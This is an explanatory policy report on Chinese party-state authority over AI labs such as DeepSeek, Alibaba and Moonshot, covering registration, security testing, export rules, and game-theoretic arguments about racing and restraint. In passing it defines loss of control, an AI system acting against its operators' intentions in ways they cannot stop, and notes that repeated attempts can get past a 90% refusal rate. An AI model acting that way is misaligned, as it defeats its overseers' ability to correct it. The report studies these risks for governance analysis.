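# Chinese party-state authority over AI labs and the prospects for restraint at home

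## The question, the Chinese labs and the bodies that govern them

China is the only country besides the United States where many companies train large, general-purpose AI models that are close to the most capable. These companies answer to a party-state, the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs. Officials register AI services before the public can use them, censor their output, and have begun to treat leading engineers as strategic assets. Since early 2026 they have restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and by September some executives' spouses and children also needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

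Although a DeepSeek researcher may need clearance to board a plane, the same officials have let DeepSeek and several of its rivals release many of their strongest models with open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input, and calls a model open when anyone may download, use and modify them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model outside the developer's own app, and the developer cannot recall it.

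The two policies don't flatly contradict each other. Downloading a model doesn't reveal how to train the next one, so a government could reasonably guard the people who know how while allowing the model's release. But together the policies make it hard to say what Beijing's authority over its AI companies amounts to, and in particular whether it could produce restraint. Restraint here means slowing, limiting or withholding the development or release of AI because of its dangers. It doesn't include censoring a chatbot's answers about politics, however strict the censorship.

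### Capacity, direction and will

Arguments about China and AI often conflate three questions. The first, capacity, is whether the leadership could enforce a decision that a lab must not train or release a model. The second, direction, is whether officials choose what labs build and how fast, rather than permitting, forbidding or rewarding what the labs have chosen. The third, will, is whether the leadership wants its labs to hold back because of the dangers.

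Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A government might be able to halt a training run but not want to. It might direct its labs closely and use that power to speed them up. It might also worry about dangerous models but be unable to detect one in time, since a model used only by researchers inside a company is much harder to see than a chatbot with millions of users. Restraint at home requires both capacity and will, but it doesn't require direction, because a state can forbid work it didn't plan.

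Who sets the pace of Chinese AI development also affects how it could be slowed. If officials in Beijing set it, Chinese AI development is one side of a contest between two states, and an agreement between the two governments could in principle slow it. If the labs are mostly racing each other for customers, investors and staff, a government that wanted a slower pace would have to overrule many firms that each benefit from moving quickly.

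The travel limits are decent evidence that the party-state has the capacity to restrain the labs, at least by controlling their people, but weak evidence that it has the will. Bloomberg's sources describe a worry that technology and talent will leak abroad, and officials could have that worry while wanting the technology built as quickly as possible.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support played a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not the sole cause. Even people who attended the same event disagree about China's will to restrain AI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes after attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese regulators still mean information control when they speak of safety, and that loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators'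 intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct) hardly figures among the labs' priorities. In the same collection, Paul Triolo calls President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety at the conference "groundbreaking". Both could be right, because Graylin's claim is about what regulators and labs do, while Triolo's is mostly about what the leadership and a growing research community have started to say.

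### The labs

A lab here is any company or institute that trains large AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the American frontier, which is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the dozens of Chinese companies that turn out competitive models. Six of them come up most often:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. It publishes its weights and intends to go on doing so.
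- Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, is a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud company. Most of its Qwen models have open weights, but it keeps some of them closed.
- ByteDance, in Beijing, is the privately held company behind TikTok. It has published some models, while its main Doubao models have been closed. Its video generator, Seedance, is among the most capable of its kind.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, is a startup backed by private investors. It makes the Kimi models and follows an open-weight strategy.
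- Z.ai, in Beijing, was founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI by researchers from Tsinghua University. Its GLM models have open weights. It sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, is a younger company whose shares also trade in Hong Kong. It too publishes weights.

Behind these stand Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, among others. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues put this down partly to competitive pressure from the success of other firms' open releases. Lab leaders told Graylin something similar in July: nobody in government was pressing them to close their weights, and Alibaba's more closed stance on certain models was a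 business decision. (That same month, news reports had Beijing considering export restrictions on advanced models, so the leaders may not have known what officials were planning.)

These are mostly commercial companies with commercial investors. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, roughly double the year before. It put the company's market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion, up from $7 billion when it listed six months earlier. A valuation so high relative to revenue rests almost entirely on investors' expectations for the company's future, which gives its managers a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

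DeepSeek is harder to classify. Graylin calls it "partially state-owned" and thinks its valuation depends on an expectation that the state will underwrite it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported the details of its October 2026 funding round, and 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) then reported them in Chinese. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of that, up from 2% of the first round in June, and about 19% of the two rounds combined. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. In each round, the national AI investment fund invested 1 billion yuan and the technology company Tencent invested 10 billion.

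Those percentages are shares of the money raised, so the state's stake in the company must be smaller. Liang led the first round himself, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that this secured his control. Jiang also reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. That goal differs somewhat from the practical applications that Gul says China as a whole cares more about. Still, the state's share of the money raised jumped from 2% to 27% within a few months. This may mean that officials want a say in the company, or only that state-owned firms wanted part of a sought-after investment, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. Shareholding is probably not the state's main means of influence, since officials restricted the travel of Alibaba's engineers without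 needing a stake in Alibaba.

### The bodies with power over them

Several Chinese agencies have authority over different parts of an AI lab's business, but none is in charge of AI as a whole, and they compete for influence.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for any AI product the public can use. It started as a regulator of online content. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, it expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022 and became the dominant technology regulator. The same office also operates under a second name as an organ of the Party, which illustrates the term party-state. The CAC can make a company file the purpose and workings of an algorithm, require it to pass a security assessment before it launches a generative AI service, and order it to change or withdraw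 a service that breaks the rules. InternetUA reported that in September the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works closely with the CAC. It writes the technical documents explaining what compliance involves, but it cannot give companies orders. After the CAC and other agencies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, TC260 drafted detailed security requirements that developers could work from.

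The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls on technology. Since October 2026, companies have had to file with it before transferring listed technology abroad, which makes it the most relevant ministry for open weights.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, hosts the office that screens foreign investment for threats to national security. This kind of review can undo a company sale, such as Meta's $2 billion purchase of the startup Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to unwind. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the Carnegie Endowment treats signing order as a rough measure of rank. The NDRC has also argued for growth within the bureaucracy, and in the same years it promoted a requirement that agencies assess a new regulation's economic effects before adopting it.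 A future proposal for restraint that would cost the labs a lot of money would probably meet resistance from the NDRC.

Two other ministries influence the resources available to labs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications and data-centre operators and oversees the electronics industry, including chips. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. It led work on the 2017 national AI plan, when policy was mostly about catching up, but lost influence once the CAC became more powerful.

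The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. Under the counter-espionage law, it can stop citizens from leaving the country if it judges that their departure would endanger national security. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article about the threats AI poses to China. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Chen's concerns ranged from political and ideological security to cyberattacks and data leaks, and he named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of these threats involve hostile people using AI. Still, the article suggests that the security services take the technology's hacking ability seriously, and that concern is closer to restraint than censorship is.

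Provincial and city governments mostly support labs rather than restrain them. They offer labs office space, some computing power and, often most valuable, access to local leaders. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge these leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Those criteria give a mayor little reason to slow down a successful lab. Local governments also seek shares in startups, but firms with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets. Their ability to resist is a small piece of evidence that the state's power to direct firms has limits.

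No body on this list exists mainly to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. Triolo describes a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards organisations that study the question, but he sees little public evidence that even the most capable evaluator among them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can legally demand access to another company's model before release.

The balance among these agencies can also change. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders loosen control over technology firms when they feel behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, how Chinese models compare with American ones is a clue to how much control to expect.

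### How far behind the Chinese labs are

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Whether any Chinese model counts depends on how close "near" has to be. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single scale, finds that every model at the top since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

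In 2026 the gap appeared to close and then open again. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By mid-September newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth, according to ABC News. K3 was also weaker in some areas than its overall rank implied. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking tasks.

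The latest ranking looks worse for China. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's commentary published by 钛媒体, reports that no Chinese model was in the Artificial Analysis top ten in early December. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 each for the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Part of the drop comes from a change in the tests. In late October Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old tests. The entrepreneur thinks the new tests are fairer because models now differ in how well they do long independent work. That seems plausible, and unpublished questions are also harder to train for, deliberately or otherwise.

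By contrast, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in October at about 3%, the lowest on record. Percentages like this can mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449. The difference is under 4% of the score, but the scale is borrowed from chess ratings and its zero point is arbitrary. Under the standard chess formula, a 54-point lead means that users would prefer the Anthropic model about 58 times in 100. This is a modest lead in user preference, and it is little evidence of whether a model can complete a day's work unaided.

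The best guess from these estimates seems to be a lag of six months to a year for December 2026, probably longer than in July. Openly published models as a group do a little better on Epoch AI's scale, where the best have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. With lags of this size, a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in an American model and then in a Chinese one within about a year. If the Chinese lab then publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware will have that ability too, and Beijing will not be able to undo the release.

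## When a ruler can stop firms from racing

In 1651, near the end of England's civil wars, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes published the best-known argument that rivals need a ruler over them. He was writing about people who might kill each other, but his argument also explains how competitors such as AI labs can end up racing even when they would all prefer a slower pace. It shows what a government would need in order to stop them, and why it might not want to.

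### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from a rough equality between people. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is safe enough to ignore the others. When two people want something they can't both have, each has reason to fear the other, and the most reasonable response is to gain power first. Hobbes calls this motive diffidence, meaning distrust, and lists it with gain and reputation as a cause of quarrel. Even people who would happily leave their neighbours alone have this motive, because they can't survive for long on defence if others keep growing stronger. The result is a condition of war even on days when nobody fights. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

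Promises alone don't solve the problem. As Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Someone who keeps a promise to disarm while others break theirs is easier to attack. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to hand the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace. Keeping a promise then becomes safe, because others have a reason to keep theirs.

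But sovereigns have no ruler above them. Hobbes describes kings as permanently "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, points out that the same sovereign powers that make social life possible at home create the anarchy abroad. Hobbes seems to have thought this anarchy worth accepting, since each ruler at least protects the subjects' work and trade.

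The three causes of quarrel fit AI labs fairly well. Labs want customers and investors, they care about their reputations, and a lab that would like three more months of testing has to consider whether a competitor will use those months to release first. Rough equality matters here too, because one of a dozen close competitors probably can't wait the way a lab with a three-year lead could.

The analogy is also weaker because labs in one country already live under a sovereign that enforces their contracts and protects their property. They are in something like Hobbes's state of nature only on matters where the sovereign has no rule or can't enforce the one it has.

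### Two labs and a fine

An invented example shows what enforcement has to achieve. Two labs each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. Each cell gives lab A's payoff and then lab B's, measured in whatever the labs care about, such as profit and standing.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A gains 2 by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and get 3 each. They would each get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

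If a government fines any lab that goes fast, each lab must weigh the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. When the expected fine exceeds 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the other lab does. A fine of 5 therefore works only if the chance of detection is above 40%, and a fine of 10 only if it is above 20%. A fine of 2 or less isn't enough even if detection is certain.

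If the threat of a fine deters every lab from racing, nobody pays it, and each lab gets 6 instead of 3. So a lab could sensibly resist slowing down alone and still welcome a rule that slows everyone. A government that wanted a slower pace would not necessarily be acting against the labs' interests, but it would have to convince each lab that the others would be fined if they raced.

The required fine also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a lab going fast against a careful rival would get 16 rather than 8, perhaps because investors expect the leader to take most of the market. The lab now gains 10 by breaking the rule while its rival obeys it, so a fine of 5 won't deter it even if officials catch every violation. If the prize grows, a fine that worked one year could easily be too small the next.

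### Two states and nobody to fine them

If the original payoffs still apply but lab B is in another country, the first government's fines can't reach it. With an expected fine of 2.5 on A for going fast, A gets 1 by being careful against a fast rival and only 0.5 by going fast, so the fine still restrains A. But A would have had 3 without the fine, and the foreign lab now gets 8, so the government has helped a competitor by restraining its own lab.

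This suggests treating the two rulers as the players. Each decides whether to restrain its own labs, and the same numbers now stand for what each country gets. If both rulers restrain their labs, both countries get 6. If only one does, its country gets 1 and the other gets 8. If neither does, both get 3. Restraint therefore leaves a country with 2 less, whatever the other ruler does. So each ruler may choose not to fine its own labs, even if fining them would be easy and both countries would be better off if both rulers did it.

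*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes competition between states in similar terms. States have no authority above them and can't count on help, so they put their own strength first and may race on AI capabilities in "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance". The paper attributes this competition to the need for security rather than a desire to dominate. The two motives can look much the same from outside, so a country's spending on AI is poor evidence of its leaders' motive.

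A ruler may still restrain its labs if enough of the danger falls at home. Suppose a ruler expects that haste by its own labs would do 3 units of damage inside the country, through harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Going fast is then worth 5 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, while being careful is worth 6 and 1. The ruler would restrain its labs without any treaty. Any expected damage above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, as the fine did for the labs. Damage from the other country's labs doesn't count, since a ruler can't prevent it by slowing its own.

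The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann suggested that every Hobbesian state has a domestic interest in self-restraint (cited in Jaede 2015, *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*). A ruler who dragged the population into a war of extermination would lose the claim to its obedience.

There are other reasons to think the two-state example is too bleak. Bull notes that states are much less fragile than people, since a state normally survives a defeat and gets another chance. Some states are also much more exposed to attack than others. On this view, a ruler can accept some risk for an agreement because getting the 1 isn't fatal.

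Bull considered whether nuclear weapons remove that difference and concluded that they had so far kept the nuclear powers in the gladiators' posture, through fear of retaliation, rather than pushing them towards a world government. If leaders in Beijing or Washington came to believe that falling behind in AI would expose them to a blow they couldn't recover from, they would have a much stronger reason to race than these payoffs imply.

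Hobbes also saw some value in agreements between states. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* argues that he never meant the comparison between states and individuals to be strict, and quotes him calling leagues between commonwealths "profitable for the time they last". Talks between the United States and China could therefore achieve something even on Hobbes's terms, particularly since the two governments deal with each other year after year and can answer cheating with cheating, whereas the example allows only a single round. But each side would have to be able to see what the other was doing. In *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes says that rulers judge their security by an adversary's forces and plans, not by their pacts with it.

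### Four tests for the evidence

The example gives four things to look for in the evidence on China: whether officials can see the relevant activity, whether they can punish it, whether their agencies act together, and whether the leadership wants restraint.

The chance of detection depends on what officials can see and what they check. In *De Cive*, Hobbes compares a ruler's informants to the threads of a spider's web, without which the spider can't know when to come out or where to go. Officials can hardly miss a public release, but if the weights are published, they can't be recalled. Work inside a company is easier to hide, and if officials would catch only one case in ten, the fine in the example would have to exceed 20. An official who reviews a chatbot's political answers also doesn't learn whether it can break into a computer network.

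To deter a firm, a penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule. *Of Punishments and Rewards*, chapter 28 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, classes any smaller harm as the price of a crime rather than a punishment for it. Ordinary fines could easily fall into this category. A fine of a tenth of annual revenue would have cost Z.ai about $10 million in 2025, which is trivial beside the rise in its market value since it listed. Closing the service or detaining the founder would be a much heavier penalty. Leaving the penalty unspecified can also deter. Hobbes observes that where the law sets no penalty, an offender has to fear an unlimited one, while an offender facing a published fine knows the worst that can happen.

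Beijing has punished large technology firms before, so its willingness to seriously hurt a lab it needs is probably more in doubt than its power to do so. *De Cive* also says that a ruler in danger of falling has to flatter a powerful subject, as a rider strokes a horse that is too fierce.

Disagreement among agencies can undo a penalty that looks large enough to deter labs from racing. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". He had in mind rival claims to supreme power, such as those of church and crown. Chinese agencies all answer to one Party leadership, so their disputes are less dangerous, but even milder failures can stop a penalty from working. Suppose the CAC notices 60% of violations and the ministry that must act on its reports does so 60% of the time. The overall chance of punishment is then 36%, so a fine of 5 has an expected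 value of 1.8, which is less than the 2 a lab gains by going fast. Or suppose the expected fine is 2.5, but a city government eager for a local success gives fast-moving labs office space and computing power worth 1. Going fast then gains them 3, so the fine no longer deters them.

Evidence about what the leadership wants is the hardest to interpret. Chapter 30 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* makes "the safety of the people" the ruler's whole duty, and defines safety to include prosperity as well as survival. A ruler could sincerely cite that duty for slowing AI down or for speeding it up, which is one reason to give speeches about safety limited weight. A rule would be better evidence if it put the labs or the country at a disadvantage in competing with the United States and made little sense except as protection against dangerous AI. Many burdensome rules, including censorship and export limits,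 would fail that test because they serve other purposes.

The state's capacity consists of monitoring, punishment and coordination, and strength in one can partly compensate for weakness in another. For example, if the chance of detection halves, doubling the fine keeps the expected penalty the same.

### Is Beijing a referee or a competitor?

A strong objection to this comparison is that Beijing is a competitor in the AI race, not a neutral power above it. Hobbes's advice in *De Cive* supports the objection. He tells rulers to have soldiers, forts and money ready before danger arrives, because after the first blow it is too late. The same reasoning would justify building data centres and training engineers now. Bull also notes that for Hobbes the sword of justice and the sword of defence are the same sword. A government that can halt a lab can usually also press it into service, so tight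 control over the labs doesn't by itself make restraint more likely, and could make it less likely under a leadership determined to win.

The objection gives good reason to doubt Beijing's will to restrain its labs, but it doesn't show that a racing government would impose no limits at all. Such a government would still want to prevent accidents and crime at home and keep dangerous capabilities from its enemies. It would probably restrain labs selectively, perhaps limiting what they may release while leaving their research alone or funding more of it. If so, there could be sound evidence both that states are racing and that labs face real limits.

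A different objection is that a state's power to forbid is little evidence of who sets the pace. This is correct, and Hobbes would have agreed. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he argues that no state can write rules for every action, so even under a sovereign with the power of life and death, subjects are free to do whatever the law doesn't cover, such as buying and selling or choosing a trade. In chapter 30 he compares laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them. So when Beijing blocks a sale or keeps an engineer in the country, we shouldn't infer that it also chooses what the labs build. The government in the example only discourages one way of working, without telling either lab what to make.

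A state that doesn't direct its labs knows less about what they are building. A ministry that only issues prohibitions has to find out that a model exists, roughly what it should be able to do and when it is due, often from people with a reason to keep quiet. It would already know these things about a model it had commissioned.

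## Registration, security assessment and content rules

China's rules for public AI services partly solve this problem by requiring labs to report a chatbot to the CAC before offering it to the public. The rules apply to every lab with a public product, and they have already slowed releases once. But officials mostly use them to control what chatbots say, and the rules don't cover models that a lab keeps in-house.

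### From finished model to public launch

The registration rules don't require a lab to tell the CAC anything while it is training a model. Its duties under those rules begin when it decides to offer the model to the public, for example as a chatbot.

The regulations require registration only for services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", terms they don't define. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese register with a British one and found that in practice the duty extends to all public-facing AI services. These include chatbots, image generators and any programming interface (API) open to outside users, even if the developer is foreign.

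The lab first registers its algorithm online. It files its business licence, names a person responsible for the algorithm and proves that this person works there. It describes the product, including how users reach each function, how many people use it each month and how it protects children. It also completes a security self-assessment on a CAC template. The template for recommendation systems focuses on bias and manipulation, while the one for generative AI focuses on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

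Model registration, which includes the security assessment, is more demanding. The lab also submits its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Staff at the local CAC office then test the model and consult the lab, often over several rounds. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part of the process, so the CAC evidently sometimes acts without one.

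Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, described the testing in ChinaTalk's July 2026 interview *China's Mythos Moment*. The company runs a battery of tests and submits the results. It also gives officials accounts and API access so they can try the model themselves, but historically it hasn't had to hand over the weights.

The CAC can refuse to register a service. Offering a service without a registration number is illegal, and a company that does so risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores also require the number before they list a new app.

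Once a chatbot is running, the lab must label the chatbot's output. Since September 2025 a mandatory national standard has set the format of visible labels and of metadata hidden in files, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm. The lab must also report any change to its registered information within ten working days, and officials can inspect the service and demand details of its training data and algorithms.

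Sheehan recalls companies holding back models for three to six months in 2023, the first year of this process, while regulators finished the generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals. That delay is not far short of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. He says approval has since become more like registration. It takes many hours of staff time, but regulators rarely refuse outright.

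The 2023 delays are probably the best evidence that Beijing can hold back AI products across an industry. They are weaker evidence that it would hold back dangerous AI, because officials were worried about content and a lab could keep training its next model while it waited for approval.

Some local governments pay companies to register. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm to encourage compliance and attract AI firms. Companies there may therefore register partly to get the subsidy.

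### How the rules grew

The CAC built this system in stages, usually by extending an existing procedure to a new kind of product.

| In force | Rule | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | Algorithm registration for systems that rank or push content |
| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | The same duty for AI-generated images, video and voice |
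| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Security assessment and registration for chatbots and similar services |
| September 2025 | Labelling rules | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content |
| November 2025 | TC260's basic safety standard | Detailed tests of training data and output |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | A clause on AI in a national statute |

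The Interim Measures matter most for the labs. The CAC's first draft, published in April 2023, was much harsher than the final version. It would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise. Providers would have had to guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, they would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Every generative service for the public would have needed a security assessment.

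The final version, published that July, required providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy and the quality of their data. It dropped the three-month deadline and limited the security assessment to services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization. It also dropped the draft's own fines of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and relied on existing laws instead, but kept the power to suspend a service. Losing the fines probably did little to weaken the CAC, since a lab could have paid so small an amount and carried on as before.

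The change in scope mattered most for restraint. The draft mentioned research and development alongside use and exempted neither. The final text excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The government therefore considered a broader rule before adopting one that does not cover unreleased models.

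Sheehan's account suggests this was because the government wondered, after ChatGPT appeared, whether its earlier crackdown on technology firms had done damage, and gave the companies more freedom. Bureaucratic politics may have contributed too. The CAC issued the draft alone, while the NDRC and other agencies with an interest in growth also signed the final version.

The Cybersecurity Law amendment outranks the CAC's own rules because it is part of a national statute, but its AI clause is general. The clause promises state support for research, training data and computing power, and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require a licence for training or list forbidden capabilities, though officials could later cite it as a basis for stricter rules.

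### What the tests measure

TC260's standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. It is officially a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model registration. Labs that in practice have to meet the standard helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and MiniMax. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

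The standard covers 31 types of risk, and some of its requirements apply to training. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. A lab that plans to release its model has to consider this months ahead. The rules therefore influence how Chinese labs train their models, but they don't limit how capable a model may become.

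The main measure for a finished model is its "qualified rate", the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks. This rate must be at least 90%. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the question bank must have at least 2,000 questions and the keyword list at least 10,000 keywords.

The standard builds on a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, which AGORA archives in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under that document, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and apply the 90% threshold to the answers. They also draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. Finally, they draw at least 300 from another bank of at least 500 that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those drawn.

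The second refusal test stops a lab from passing with a chatbot that avoids all political questions. The chatbot must answer questions on topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes. Officials want it to give acceptable answers to these questions, and such a chatbot is harder to build than one that avoids them.

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the country's image and promoting separatism or terrorism, along with violence and obscenity. The next three are discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and infringement of other people's rights. The last is inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice. None of the groups covers a model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone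 make a biological weapon.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standards, concludes that they reflect the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable (CSET, 2025). It also questions how closely companies will follow them in the rush to build new models.

A 90% pass mark makes some sense for content, because one bad answer in ten to deliberately difficult questions is embarrassing but rarely disastrous. It would be far too low for dangerous requests. If a model refused 90% of requests to write a working cyberattack, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated attempts would still be a problem, so a test for a dangerous capability needs to show whether a determined user can get the model to comply at all.

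### What officials learn from the register

Pi and colleagues studied the register by reading the legal texts, official guidance and filing templates, and compiling the lists of approved algorithms that the CAC publishes as Word documents. By November 2025 the lists held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI made up nearly 88% of registrations by the study's count, although the figures for its two categories, services offered directly to users (67.3%) and technical support for other companies (20%), add up to 87.3%.

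About three quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm. DeepSeek had only two entries, although it was already one of the best-known labs in the world. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous.

The CAC therefore knew about DeepSeek early, and it receives much more detail than it publishes. Its published list gives each product one line, whether it is a small tutoring app or a frontier chatbot. But even the full filing, which covers a product's purpose, data and safeguards, doesn't show how capable the next model will be.

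The separate list of generative AI services that had completed the fuller filing was much shorter, with 346 entries by April 2025, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Sheehan says officials know the important developers individually, and the list is short enough to make that possible. He says that a year or two before his interview, the CAC was calling in the companies' policy staff every week, at one point to discuss what the Hollywood writers' strikes might mean for China.

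Officials may learn more from these informal contacts than from the forms. Kevin Xu, a technology writer who took part in the same interview, says no Chinese company has released a model to the public without first alerting the regulator or registering. Sheehan thinks surprising the CAC with a powerful model would be "self-destructive", even for a lab that had met every written requirement.

It is much less clear how carefully officials check the filings. Pi and colleagues, who studied how the system works on paper, say outsiders can't easily observe how regulators verify technical submissions or whether the regulators have the staff to do it. The volume of paperwork is therefore poor evidence of what officials understand about a model.

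### Release, not training

Because of the research exemption, these rules control the release of models rather than their development. A lab can train a model, test it, and use it to write code or help build the next model without registering it. A check before launch comes at a reasonable time to stop criminals from misusing a public chatbot, but it could come too late to prevent harm from loss of control, which could happen while only the lab's own researchers are using the model.

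The rules also work poorly for later versions of a model. Sheehan understands that companies don't run the full battery of tests for every update, and he notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have published on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. This may be good enough for political content, since a new version usually keeps its predecessor's filters, but a capability such as hacking can improve sharply between two versions with nearly the same name.

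Open-weight models are also hard to regulate under the Interim Measures, which apply to services. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware isn't using the developer's service, and can remove the filters that the CAC tested. The Commerce Ministry's export registration covers some of what these rules don't.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

The CAC's powers continue after launch, and in September 2026 it used them to investigate two of the country's leading labs. The inquiry began with allegations by the US company Anthropic of illicit distillation, meaning the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic included the allegations in a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10.

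*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12.1 million. DeepSeek's exchanges took place within 14 days in July, an average of about ten per second. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

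Jayaprakash reported for Reuters that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and using the replies as training data. If the accusation is true, a person in China could have typed something confidential into a Chinese chatbot without knowing that it would be forwarded to an American company.

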